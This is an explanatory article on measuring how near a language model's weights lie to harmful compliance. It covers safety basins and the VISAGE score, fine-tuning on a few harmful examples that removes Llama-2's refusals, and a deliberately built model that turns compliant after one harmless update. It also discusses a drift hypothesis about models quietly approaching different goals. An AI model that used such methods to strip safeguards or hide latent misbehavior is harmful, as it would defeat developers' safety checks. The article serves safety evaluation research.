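# Measuring How Near a Trained Model Lies to a Target Behavior in Parameter Space

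## What it means for a model to be near a behavior

A neural network turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A small modern chatbot has several billion of them. If each weight is treated as a coordinate, a full set of weights is a single point, and the space of all such points is the network's parameter space. The chatbot that developers release is one point in this space. Most other points are networks that output gibberish, but some are fluent chatbots that behave in ways the developers worked to prevent. The distance between a model and a misbehaving version of itself matters to anyone who releases the model or trains it further, because later changes to the weights may produce that version, intentionally or not.

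Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, gave 520 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-chat, a chat model with about seven billion weights that Meta released in 2023. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no refusal phrase, and one of the 520 succeeded (0.19 percent). After they trained the model a little further on ten harmful examples, the success rate rose to 85.2 percent. The refusing model and the compliant one are both points in the same space of about seven billion dimensions, and a short course of training is enough to move from the first to the second.

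Training moves a network through parameter space. It uses a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the word that comes next. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, shifts all the weights a small step that way, and repeats. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one moment during training. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on a much smaller and more specialized set of examples. Meta fine-tuned a general text predictor into a chatbot that refuses, and Peng and colleagues removed the refusals by fine-tuning it further. In a longer run, on 100 harmful examples, they saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, and the checkpoints moved steadily away from the original model.

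The loss landscape treats the loss at each point in parameter space as a height, and gradient descent moves downhill in it. A flat direction is one in which the weights can move without changing the loss, and large networks have many. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the ones that follow from the design of the network itself. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with all their connections, gives a different point in parameter space but exactly the same function. With some common types of neuron, so does multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Other flat directions keep the loss on the training data constant but change the network's answers to other inputs. A chat model could in principle move along such a direction and lose some of its refusals, if nothing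 in the training data tested them.

A plateau is a stretch of training during which the loss and the measured behavior stay constant within noise, though the weights can keep changing. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on algorithmic tasks and observed long plateaus followed by sudden improvement. Before the improvement, the part of the network that selects which earlier symbols to use was already changing toward its final form. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) traces similar plateaus to points where the gradient almost vanishes, so each training step makes very little progress.

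### Why behavior alone does not show nearness

Testing Llama-2-7B-chat on 520 requests measures its behavior at one point in parameter space. Its nearness to a target behavior depends on how the model behaves at surrounding points, which can differ between two models that give the same answers.

Two models that behave identically can lie at different distances from a target behavior. For example, a network with two weights might multiply its input x by w₁ and then by w₂, so that its output is w₂w₁x. The settings (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both return the input unchanged, so no test of inputs and outputs could tell them apart. If the target behavior is doubling the input, w₁w₂ must equal 2. The shortest straight-line distance from (1, 1) to a setting that doubles the input is 0.59. From (10, 0.1) it is about 0.10, because raising w₂ from 0.1 to 0.2 is enough.

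Gradient descent also treats the two settings differently. One step of size η on a training example changes the product w₁w₂ by approximately

−ηgx(w₁² + w₂²),

where g is the rate at which the loss changes with the output. The bracket equals 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1), so the same example moves the lopsided network's behavior fifty times as far. Some optimization methods exploit this on purpose: *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) describes one that jumps to another point of equal loss precisely because the gradient there is different.

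However, the comparison depends on how distance is measured. Raising both weights by 41 percent doubles the output from either starting point, so in percentage terms the two settings are equally far from the target. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) describes raw distance in parameter space as hard to interpret for this reason.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove a general version of the two-weight trick. They replace the two weights with matrices W₁ and W₂, and the rescaling with any invertible matrix A. The layers AW₁ and W₂A⁻¹ compute the same function as W₁ and W₂, but their gradients differ. Given enough hidden neurons, one can choose A so that a single gradient step on a harmless dataset makes the network produce a forbidden answer picked in advance. So querying a model, however extensively, cannot certify that it will still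 behave well after an update.

They trained a copy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a smaller relative of the running example, to refuse harmful requests but comply with them after a single gradient step on 32 harmless instructions. On requests from AdvBench, which Peng and colleagues also used, a judge model rated 97.5 percent of the original model's replies safe and 95.4 percent of the copy's. After one step on the harmless instructions, the share rated safe was 97.3 percent for the original and 8.5 percent for the copy. When the step used school mathematics problems instead, the copy's share was still 92.3 percent. A statement about nearness therefore has to specify the kind of change, because the copy was very near to compliance in the direction that ordinary instructions push the weights but much less near in the direction that mathematics problems push them.

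Bakman and colleagues built this fragility deliberately and do not claim that ordinary training commonly produces it. Before the update, their copy already scores slightly differently from the original, so a broad enough test might tell the two apart.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence on this point because its experiment did not try to make a model fragile. Lee and colleagues trained one small language model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model and a randomly initialized network to imitate the oracle on text in both languages until their outputs nearly matched the oracle's. At that stage, all three models handled Korean equally badly. When each was then trained on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it quickly, while the other two learned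 it slowly and at about the same pace. Imitation had changed the bilingual model's behavior but left the model near its earlier behavior. The experiment gave the same result with multiplication and division in place of Korean.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports a comparable gap between checkpoints from two methods of removing knowledge. The checkpoints still showed almost exactly the same small amount of the knowledge and had roughly the same loss on general text, but one method's checkpoints recovered more of the knowledge when retrained.

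Part of the explanation lies in the features a network computes before its last layer turns them into an answer. In *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) consider two networks that give the same outputs on a set of inputs, and update only the last layer of each, by one step on one example. They prove that the networks will still agree after every such update only if the inner product of the features of any two inputs is the same in both networks. Before the update, the networks can give the same answers even if these inner products differ.

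The difference is easiest to see in networks that draw. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that output the same picture of a skull. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by selecting which ones would have offspring. The other was trained by gradient descent to copy the picture. Turning a single weight of the Picbreeder network up or down makes the skull's mouth open and close smoothly, while changing weights in the gradient-trained network mostly smears or breaks the image. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) borrows the phrase "adjacent possible" for what lies near a network's weights. An open-mouthed skull is in the Picbreeder network's adjacent possible. The mouth weight was picked because it makes a good demonstration,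 but the broader contrast between coherent and incoherent variation holds across many weights in Kumar and colleagues' comparison. Networks that draw one image are, however, very different from chatbots.

The differences are smaller among ordinary released chat models. Vicuna-7B, another chat model built on Llama 2, complied with 2.5 percent of the 520 harmful instructions before fine-tuning and 89.2 percent after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, compared with 85.2 percent for Llama-2-7B-chat. Both models were near compliance, but this could not be seen from their initial scores.

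### The drift hypothesis

Nearness is also of interest because of an idea from evolutionary biology. Many different genotypes produce the same phenotype, the organism's form and function. A set of such genotypes connected by single mutations is called a neutral network (unrelated to artificial neural networks). *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality* (2007) describes neutral networks as plateaus on which a population drifts because no member has a significant fitness advantage. Genotypes on the same plateau can have different neighbors, so a drifting population may come within one mutation of a phenotype that was initially more than one mutation away. *Degenerate neutrality creates evolvable fitness landscapes* (2009) measures evolvability by counting the distinct phenotypes directly accessible from a neutral network.

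The drift hypothesis applies this picture to training. Where the loss is flat, gradient descent does not correct changes in the weights, so the random choice of training examples can move them. Over a long plateau, a network might move far without any change in its test scores and end up near a region of parameter space whose networks pursue a different goal. Training could not have reached that region from the point where the plateau began, but now one small step might be enough for the network to adopt the new goal. "Goal" means roughly what it does in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019): the objective of a network that itself searches for good solutions, which may differ from the objective that gradient descent was optimizing.

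This hypothesis so far rests mostly on analogy. *selection for selectability inductive biases in evolution*, a LessWrong forum post, compares neutral networks to flat directions and suggests that both evolution and training drift wherever differences are smaller than the noise. The post supports the parallel with shared patterns and includes no experiment in which a network drifts toward a new behavior.

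In the two-weight network, moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 leaves the output unchanged but cuts the straight-line distance to the nearest weights that implement doubling from 0.59 to 0.10. Gradient descent with infinitely small steps would never make that move, because it keeps w₁² − w₂² constant. Movement along the curve has to come from something else, such as noise or the finite size of real steps. Whether these move large networks far enough to matter is an empirical question.

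### Four ways to measure nearness

Researchers have approached the distance between a model and a behavior in four ways, and each answers a different question.

| Family | What the experimenter does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Perturb | Adds random changes of increasing size to the weights | How much undirected change does the present behavior survive? |
| Fine-tune | Trains the model until the target behavior appears | How much further training separates the model from the behavior? |
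| Count | Limits the change to a few directions, weights or bits | How small can a sufficient change be? |
| Compare | Takes a reference model that already shows the behavior and examines the route to it | How far away is one known example, and what lies in between? |

Different measures of nearness can give different answers. Peng and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-chat still refuses after its weights are moved a moderate distance in a random direction, although fine-tuning on ten well-chosen examples is enough to end the refusals. In a space of billions of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the path that harmful fine-tuning takes, so random changes hardly ever follow it. Counting the neurons that must change can make a behavior look very close. Bakman and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues (2024) in which removing a small number of neurons was enough to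 break a model's refusals, but this requires knowing which neurons to remove.

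## Defining the target behavior and choosing a distance

Before measuring how near Llama-2-7B-chat is to complying with harmful requests, an experimenter has to decide which networks count as complying and how to measure the size of a weight change, and either choice can reverse the result.

### Scores and thresholds

A target behavior needs a score S, which gives a number to every setting of the weights θ. The score might be the share of 520 harmful instructions that the network follows. It also needs a threshold τ. The target set contains every setting whose score reaches the threshold:

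T = {θ : S(θ) ≥ τ}.

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's safe region as the nearby weights whose harmfulness score stays at or below a threshold.

The threshold alone can create or remove a difference between two models. Ten harmful examples brought Llama-2-7B-chat to 85.2 percent compliance and Vicuna-7B to 89.2 percent. With fifty examples, Peng and colleagues reached 90.2 and 94.0 percent. At a threshold of 85 percent, ten examples bring either model into the target set. At 88 percent, ten are still enough for Vicuna, but Llama reaches the threshold only in the fifty-example run, so Vicuna looks five times nearer. At 90 percent, both models reach it only in the fifty-example run, and the difference disappears. The four-point gap after ten examples is also about twice the standard error for 520 instructions, which is not large. Reporting the number of examples needed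 at several thresholds is safer than reporting it at one.

The score that takes the least compute is a keyword test. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses a typical one, which counts a reply as compliance if it has at least ten characters and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. This test misclassifies refusals in unusual words and replies that apologize and then comply.

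Keyword tests have a worse problem when the weights change. Peng and colleagues moved the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat so far in a random direction that the model answered a harmful request with fragments such as "group, and the un-verification of the system". That text contains no refusal, so a keyword test would count it as compliance. Since most networks in parameter space write gibberish like this, the test would put most of them in the target set. The keyword test made the opposite error with the base model that Meta turned into the chatbot. The base model had no safety training, but it sometimes repeated the chatbot's standing instructions about being safe and ethical, and the test counted this as refusing.

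A judge model is a language model that reads the request and the reply and decides whether the reply complies. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge with a keyword test and a classifier trained on human preferences. Three chat models were given 50 harmful requests translated into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The keyword test reported success in 96.0 percent of cases, the classifier in 62.7 percent, and the judge in 2.7 percent. Many of Vicuna's replies only translated the request back into English. When the requests were wrapped in a science-fiction story, however, the judge reported success in 37.3 percent of cases and the classifier in none. Which of these two tests is stricter therefore depends on how the request is presented, and they can put different networks in the target set.

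The measured distance also depends on the number of attempts allowed per request. Llama-2-7B-chat gave no compliant reply when Nguyen and colleagues asked each of the 50 requests once, in its original wording. They then sampled 100 replies to each request. The keyword test found at least one success for every request, and the judge found at least one for half of them. If the score counts a request as answered when any of 100 replies satisfies the judge, and the threshold is 50 percent, the released model is already in the target set and its distance is zero.

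Evidence on how far to trust judges is mixed. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six automatic evaluators with human labels on 400 replies, and the best agreed with the humans on 92.3 percent. That evaluator and the dataset came from the same research group's paper, which may have helped it. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), the measured success of one attack ranged from 6 to 88 percent depending on which language model acted as judge, although the judge also guided the attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges did no better than chance on average when humans audited their verdicts on replies to a range of attacks. Networks with altered weights may write even stranger replies. An experimenter can guard against judging errors by labeling a sample of those replies by hand and admitting a network to the target set only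 if it also keeps most of its general ability.

A likelihood score is the probability, usually as a logarithm, that the network gives to a harmful reply written in advance, so no replies need to be judged. Gradient descent can raise this score directly, because the score changes with every small change in the weights. But a large change in likelihood can leave behavior almost the same. If the probability of a harmful reply rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the model still almost never gives it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found that likelihood scores change smoothly as the weights move in a random direction, whereas scores that count successes stay constant and then collapse. Because likelihood scores change smoothly, there is no natural place to set the threshold.

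### The distance from a point to a set

Given a target set, the distance from a model to the behavior is the size of the smallest weight change that enters the set:

d(θ, T) = min ‖δ‖ over all changes δ for which θ + δ is in T.

The norm ‖δ‖ is usually the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. For the two-weight network, when the target behavior is doubling the input, T is the curve w₁w₂ = 2.

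Nobody can compute this minimum for a language model, but researchers can search for a nearby setting that shows the behavior, for example by fine-tuning. If the search ends at a setting θ′ inside the target set, the distance is at most ‖θ′ − θ‖. It may be smaller, since the search may have missed a nearer compliant network. A search that never enters the set gives no bound, because other data, a different learning rate or more steps might have succeeded. A claim that a model is far from a behavior is therefore only as good as the searches behind it. Comparisons between models also need equal search effort, or the model that received the better search will look nearer.

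A guarantee in the other direction is possible, but only for a modified model. Chen and colleagues use a technique called randomized smoothing, which adds fresh random noise of standard deviation σ to every weight before the model answers. Suppose the noisy model has an average safety score of p, between 0 and 1. If someone then shifts the underlying weights by δ, the average score remains at least

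Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model of about the same size as Llama-2-7B-chat, Chen and colleagues give σ = 0.003 and p of at least 0.9. The average score then cannot fall below one half until the weights have moved about 0.0038. The noise itself moves the weights by roughly 250, because it touches each of some seven billion weights. The guaranteed distance is therefore about 65,000 times shorter than random moves after which the model usually stays safe. It also says nothing about the ordinary model that runs without noise.

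Distance from a point to a set of solutions appeared earlier in meta-learning, which looks for starting weights from which a network can learn many tasks quickly. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2018) introduced a method called Reptile. It trains briefly on one task, moves the starting weights part of the way toward the result, and repeats with another task. One explanation in the paper defines W_τ as the set of all optimal weights for task τ and looks for the starting point φ that minimizes the average of

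½ D(φ, W_τ)²,

where D is the Euclidean distance from φ to the nearest point of W_τ. Gradient descent on this quantity would move φ a fraction ε of the way toward that nearest point P(φ) each time:

φ ← (1 − ε)φ + εP(φ).

Since no one can calculate P(φ) exactly, Reptile substitutes the weights it reaches after k steps of ordinary training on the task.

The substitution has the same weakness as using fine-tuning to measure distance, because training may not stop at the nearest solution. The paper calls the argument informal and gives more weight to another explanation, that Reptile makes the gradients from different batches of a task point in similar directions. The argument still distinguishes low loss from nearness, because many starting points can have the same lowest average loss over the tasks, but typically only one has the lowest average squared distance to the tasks' solutions.

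### Rescaling and its repairs

Euclidean distance depends on how a network stores its function, as the two-weight network showed. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) applied the same kind of rescaling to whole layers of rectified neurons, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. They could increase the curvature of the loss at a minimum as much as they liked without changing the network's function. They also proved that, for a network with one hidden layer, the region of almost constant loss around a minimum has infinite volume.

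Distance to a target set is just as easy to manipulate. Similar rescalings are possible in chatbots, whose attention layers compare words by multiplying queries by keys. Multiplying the query weights by 10 and dividing the key weights by 10 leaves the comparison unchanged.

Ordinary training can cause the same confusion. In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) trained an image classifier with small and with large batches of examples. The small-batch solution looked flatter until they turned on weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. It then looked sharper, although it still made fewer errors on new images. The reversal happened because a fixed amount of noise disturbs small weights more than large ones. Without weight decay, the weights also grew steadily during training, so a later checkpoint could seem farther from a behavior merely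 because its weights were larger.

The usual repair is to normalize the direction of change. Peng and colleagues draw a random direction d and rescale the part dᵢ that belongs to each layer i:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) ‖θᵢ‖.

A step of 0.1 along d̂ then moves each layer by 10 percent of its own size. This corrects for the rescaling of whole layers but not of single neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with incoming weights of size 10 and 0.1. A 10 percent step changes the layer by about 1. A random direction spreads that change roughly evenly, so each neuron changes by about 0.7, which is 7 percent for the large neuron and 700 percent for the small one. The small neuron may matter just as much to the output if its outgoing weights are large.

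Li and colleagues instead scale the change to each neuron's incoming weights separately, a method called filter normalization. They found that sharpness measured this way tracked errors on new images better than sharpness measured with layer-wise scaling. Scaling the change to each weight by that weight's own size would be too restrictive, since a weight of zero could never move.

Normalization also has drawbacks. A distance in percentages depends on the starting point. Raising a weight from 1 to 2 changes it by 100 percent, while lowering it back changes it by only 50 percent. Normalization also leaves other equivalences in place, such as the invertible matrices that Bakman and colleagues used to make a model fragile. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) points out that when normalization keeps the weights under control, a layer's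 outputs can still change without limit.

Another option is to compare the models' outputs instead of their weights. For language models, the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much one model's next-word probabilities differ from another's, averaged over a chosen collection of text. Dinh and colleagues note that this quantity does not depend on how the weights represent the function. The choice of text matters, however, because a chatbot and a copy that never refuses may give nearly the same probabilities on recipes and very different ones on requests for weapons. Output distance also cannot distinguish models that give the same answers but need different amounts of fine-tuning to reach the target behavior.

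Fisher information connects weights to outputs. It measures how fast a network's output probabilities change as its weights move. For a small change δ, the divergence between the old and new outputs is approximately

½ δᵀF(θ)δ,

where F(θ) is the Fisher information matrix at the current weights. One can use it to measure the length of a path through parameter space by how much the outputs change along the way. If the two-weight network's output is the mean of a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and its inputs have an average square of 1, the shortest path to doubling has length 1 from both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). The effect of rescaling has gone, but so has the fact that one gradient step moves the lopsided network fifty times as far.

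This kind of distance is also hard to use. Dinh and colleagues explain that a metric based on changes in behavior varies from point to point and gives zero length to moves that leave the function unchanged. If an experimenter computes F on the training data alone, a path that keeps the outputs on those data constant has zero length, even if it ends in the target set. The distance would then not measure the movement that the drift hypothesis describes. For a model with seven billion weights, the full matrix also has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. A common shortcut keeps only the diagonal, but this treats each weight separately and so doesn't account for changes that cancel out, such as raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same small amount at (1, 1).

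### Two models that swap places

Measures can disagree even when rescaling plays no part. Take a parameter space with two axes, and let the loss on the target behavior be half the sum of curvature times squared offset:

L = ½(0.1x² + y²),

where x and y are the offsets from the ideal weights. The curvature is 0.1 along x and 1 along y. The target set contains all points with a loss of at most 0.01, which form an ellipse that extends 0.447 from the center along x and 0.141 along y. Model A sits at x = 1, y = 0. Model B sits at x = 0, y = 2.

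The point of the ellipse nearest each model lies on the same axis as that model, so model A is 1 − 0.447 = 0.55 from the target set and model B is 2 − 0.141 = 1.86 from it.

If we now fine-tune both by gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5, each step multiplies the offset along an axis by 1 − 0.5 × curvature, because the gradient is the curvature times the offset. For A this factor is 0.95, so its offset is 0.463 after 15 steps, just outside the set, and 0.440 after 16, just inside. For B the factor is 0.5, so its offset falls from 2 to 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, and it enters the set on the fourth step. B starts more than three times as far away but reaches the set in a quarter of the steps because its path is steeper.

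| Measure | Model A | Model B | Nearer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target loss at the start | 0.05 | 2 | A |
| Euclidean distance to the target set | 0.55 | 1.86 | A |
| Gradient descent steps, learning rate 0.5 | 16 | 4 | B |
| Steps of fixed length 0.1 | 6 | 19 | A |

The last row replaces gradient descent with a method that always moves 0.1 toward lower loss. Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, behaves somewhat like this early in training, because it divides out much of the gradient's size. With such a method, the number of steps again depends on the distance, so A is nearer and needs fewer steps. The number of fine-tuning steps therefore depends on the optimizer and learning rate as well as the model.

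The number of steps also depends on the threshold. With gradient descent and a threshold of 0.04 instead of 0.01, both models need three steps. At 0.045, A needs two and B still needs three.

### Choosing a measure for the question

The right measure depends on what might change the weights. Chen and colleagues moved Qwen2.5-7B along several directions, scaled to the same length. Moderate moves in random directions preserved its test scores, but even the smallest move they tried in the most damaging direction destroyed all the abilities they tested. Moving in the direction of an official update to the model had much the same effect as moving in a random direction. Moving in the direction of ten training steps on harmful examples quickly destroyed the model's safety but preserved its mathematics and coding abilities.

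For accidental changes, such as small errors from storing the weights less precisely, the natural measure is the random-direction radius, which is how far the weights can move in a typical random direction before the behavior changes. Measuring it requires normalization and a score that does not classify gibberish as the target behavior. A large radius gives little protection against a deliberately chosen change.

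For deliberate changes, the corresponding measure is the worst-case radius, the distance to the boundary in the most damaging direction. Any value found by searching is an upper bound on this radius. An attacker who can fine-tune the model may care little about distance, because examples and computing time are the limits. The least fine-tuning that any known method needs, measured in those terms, is therefore often more informative. In the example above, an attacker using gradient descent would reach the target behavior sooner from model B, even though A is closer.

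For ordinary further training, the measure is the number of fine-tuning steps, examples or tokens before the target behavior appears, using the data, optimizer and learning rate that the developer intends to use. Changing only the data can change this number completely, as it did for the fragile model that Bakman and colleagues built.

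## Perturbing the weights at random: safety basins and their limits

Random perturbation needs less preparation than the other ways of measuring nearness. The experimenter needs a model and a test of its behavior, but no harmful training examples and no second model for comparison. Peng and colleagues applied it to refusals as follows:

1. Draw a random number from a bell curve for each of the model's weights. Together these numbers form a direction in parameter space.
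2. Rescale the part of the direction that belongs to each layer until it is as long as the layer's own weights.
3. Add α times this direction to the weights, for a series of values of α between −0.5 and 0.5.
4. At each value, give the altered model 80 harmful instructions and record the share that it does not refuse.

A negative α moves the model in the opposite direction. The model always picked the most probable next word, so random sampling did not affect the score.

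Peng and colleagues did this with Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5. In all four, the attack success rate stayed at the original model's low level while α was small, then rose almost vertically. They called the flat region the safety basin. Its extent along a typical random direction is the model's random-direction radius. The basins differed in depth and width, and the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 had a wider one than the 7-billion-weight version. Peng and colleagues found a similar shape when they replaced the keyword test with a classifier model, Llama Guard 2, and when they used a second set of harmful requests, based on the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI.

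Just outside the basin, a model can still write fluently but no longer refuse. Peng and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-chat at five points along one random direction, asking each time for a tutorial on creating and distributing viruses. The original model and the model at α = 0.25 refused. At α = −0.25 the model began to list guidelines, although the first was mostly about identifying the needs of the person the reader wants to help. It also still solved an arithmetic problem at that point. On 80 general questions, a measure of fluency stayed good until α passed about 0.4 in either direction. Beyond that, the model begins to produce gibberish, which a keyword test wrongly counts as compliance. Random steps can therefore reach networks that comply, but these steps are very large.

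The basin also depends on which requests are used to test the model. Llama-2-7B-chat answered four of six harmful prompts that automated searches had tuned to get past its refusals. For these prompts, slight random changes to the weights made the model safer. If the target behavior were answering such prompts, random changes would tend to move the model away from it.

### The VISAGE score

Peng and colleagues condensed the curve into one number, VISAGE, short for "volumetric index for safety alignment guided by explanation". If S(α) is the attack success rate in percent, the safety margin at α is 100 − S(α), and VISAGE is its average:

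VISAGE = E[100 − S(α)], with α uniform between −0.5 and 0.5 and S(α) < 100.

They stopped at half the norm because the models were completely broken beyond it. For Llama-2-7B-chat, they drew eight random directions. The average over three was close to the average over all eight, so they used three from then on.

Despite its name, the VISAGE score may not measure the basin's size. The condition S(α) < 100 excludes points where all attacks succeed. Read literally, the definition gives a score of 100 to any model whose success rate is 0 inside the basin and 100 outside, however wide the basin is. If the excluded points counted as zero instead, a score of 85 for such a model would correspond to a basin extending to α = ±0.43. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth within the basin and leave measures of width to future work, so it is not a substitute for the random-direction radius.

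The VISAGE paper also tests whether the metric predicts how quickly fine-tuning on harmful examples breaks a model's refusals. The table gives the attack success rate on all 520 instructions.

| Model | VISAGE | Before fine-tuning | After 10 examples | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 85.32 | 0.19% | 85.2% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | 73.26 | 2.5% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 96.7% |

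The model with the higher VISAGE score stayed safer after the same amount of fine-tuning, as predicted. But two models are weak evidence that VISAGE predicts this, because any property that differs between them has an even chance of ranking them correctly. The success rate before fine-tuning, which is much easier to measure, gives the same ranking. The gap between the models also shrinks from 4.0 points after ten examples to 1.3 points after 100, and the latter is about equal to the standard error. VISAGE ranks Llama-3-8B-Instruct above both models and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 between them, but Peng and colleagues did not fine-tune either one to test these rankings.

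The scores are also uncertain. A second table in the same paper gives Vicuna-7B-v1.5 a score of 77.37 with its default system prompt, instead of 73.26. The two models stay in the same order, but the gap between them falls from 12 points to 8. Changing the system prompt can shift a score much more. Removing it lowers the score of an earlier version of Mistral's model from 74.11 to 20.78, with no change to the weights. A VISAGE score therefore describes a model together with its system prompt, and a comparison of two checkpoints has to keep the prompt fixed.

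Later researchers have adopted the score anyway. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses it to compare ways of repairing the safety of a fine-tuned Qwen model. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) averages over 100 random directions instead of three and tracks how far VISAGE has fallen since the start of fine-tuning. Tracking this fall is close to what a test of the drift hypothesis would need, but it assumes that a lower VISAGE score means the model is nearer to harmful behavior.

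### Most directions and the worst direction

Peng and colleagues thought that the basin shape was unique to safety. When they tested Llama-2-7B-chat on multiple-choice questions about algebra, American history and foreign policy, its accuracy changed gradually with α, and its algebra accuracy peaked at α = 0.2. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) found basins for abilities as well, in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective* (later retitled *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*). In their account, pre-training creates a wide basin of basic language ability, and fine-tuning creates smaller basins inside it for mathematics, coding and safety. Like Peng and colleagues, they found that larger models have larger basins.

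Chen and colleagues call the curve along a random direction the most-case landscape, because most directions give a similar curve. They call the curve along the most damaging direction the worst-case landscape. For Qwen2.5-7B, the most-case landscape has a flat floor, the worst-case landscape does not, and the curves along fine-tuning directions fall between the two.

For the most-case landscape, Chen and colleagues guarantee with 99 percent confidence that more than 90 percent of random directions form a basin when the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01. Testing 44 random directions would be enough for such a guarantee if all of them formed basins. If only 90 percent of directions formed a basin, the chance of 44 successes in a row would be 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1 percent.

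The noise level in this guarantee, 0.01, is hard to reconcile with other numbers in the paper. Elsewhere Chen and colleagues use 0.003 as the size of the basin, and in one of their experiments the coding score is already zero at 0.006, so the guarantee cannot apply to coding in that model. It also leaves out up to 10 percent of directions and places no bound on the worst one.

The basin may also be an artifact of how the experiments score replies. Suppose a model gives a 99 percent probability to starting its reply with a refusal and 1 percent to starting with compliance. If it always picks the more probable start, noise can lower the probability of refusal to 51 percent without changing the reply. One more small change then turns the refusal into compliance. A count of refusals would stay flat and then drop suddenly, even if the probabilities had been shifting steadily from the first small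 step. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the curve became smooth when they scored likelihood instead of successes.

They reply that the basins are not an artifact of thresholding, but they concede that thresholding plays some part, and their evidence that it is not the whole explanation comes from a single prompt. The steepness of the wall in Peng and colleagues' curves is better evidence that the edge is real. Their score averages over 80 instructions, so it would rise gradually if each instruction switched from refusal to compliance at its own distance. A sudden jump means that most of the instructions switch at about the same distance.

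The smooth curve is still a reason for caution when using basin width to measure nearness. Two models can have basins of equal width even if one already assigns much more probability to compliance, a difference that counting refusals would miss.

Yang and colleagues describe the basin as narrow because its width depends on the direction. They subtracted the weights of an unaligned model from those of its aligned version to get an alignment direction. The model stayed safe over a long distance along this direction but quickly became unsafe in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. The harmful direction was almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, and they concluded that the danger to safety comes from departing from the alignment direction.

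The first finding agrees with the contrast Chen and colleagues report between random and harmful directions, but the conclusion is too strong. In a space of billions of dimensions, nearly every direction is almost perpendicular to the alignment direction, including the random ones along which Peng and colleagues found wide basins. Some property more specific than being perpendicular to alignment must make harmful fine-tuning dangerous.

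### Why a wide basin can have a close exit

A model can be safe along thousands of random directions and still be very near a compliant version of itself. The reason is geometric. Take a random step of length L in a space with D dimensions. By Pythagoras, the squares of its components along the D axes add up to L². No axis is special, so each square is L²/D on average, and the typical component is

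L/√D.

The same holds for any other fixed direction, including the one straight to the nearest compliant network. In two dimensions, a random step typically moves 71 percent of its length along a given direction. In 100 dimensions, this falls to 10 percent, and with seven billion weights, where √D is about 84,000, it falls to 0.0012 percent. A random step therefore has to be about 84,000 times as long as a direct step to get equally far toward the compliant network.

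Drawing more random directions barely helps. A random step's component along a fixed direction follows a bell curve, so the best of 1,000 steps makes about three times as much progress as a typical one. That best step would still have to be more than 25,000 times as long as the direct step to make the same progress.

Chen and colleagues take the size of the basin to be about 251, the distance that noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 moves a model with seven billion weights. Fine-tuning on harmful data from AdvBench moved the weights by 0.071. The random step is about 3,500 times as long, but its component along the fine-tuning direction is typically 0.003, about 4 percent of the distance that fine-tuning covered. They do not give a safety score for the fine-tuned model, so it is unclear whether moving 0.071 was enough to end its refusals.

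For a random step to move as far in that direction as fine-tuning did, the noise would need a standard deviation of 0.071. But noise of 0.006, less than a tenth of that, already ruined the model, reducing its coding score to zero. The edge of a basin therefore mostly shows how much simultaneous disturbance in billions of directions the model can tolerate, and gives little information about how far away the nearest compliant network is.

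The two distances can therefore change independently. Training could make a model more tolerant of noise, and so widen its basin, while bringing it closer to compliance along one particular direction. It could also do the reverse. So a wider basin at a later checkpoint is not evidence that the model is farther from a harmful behavior.

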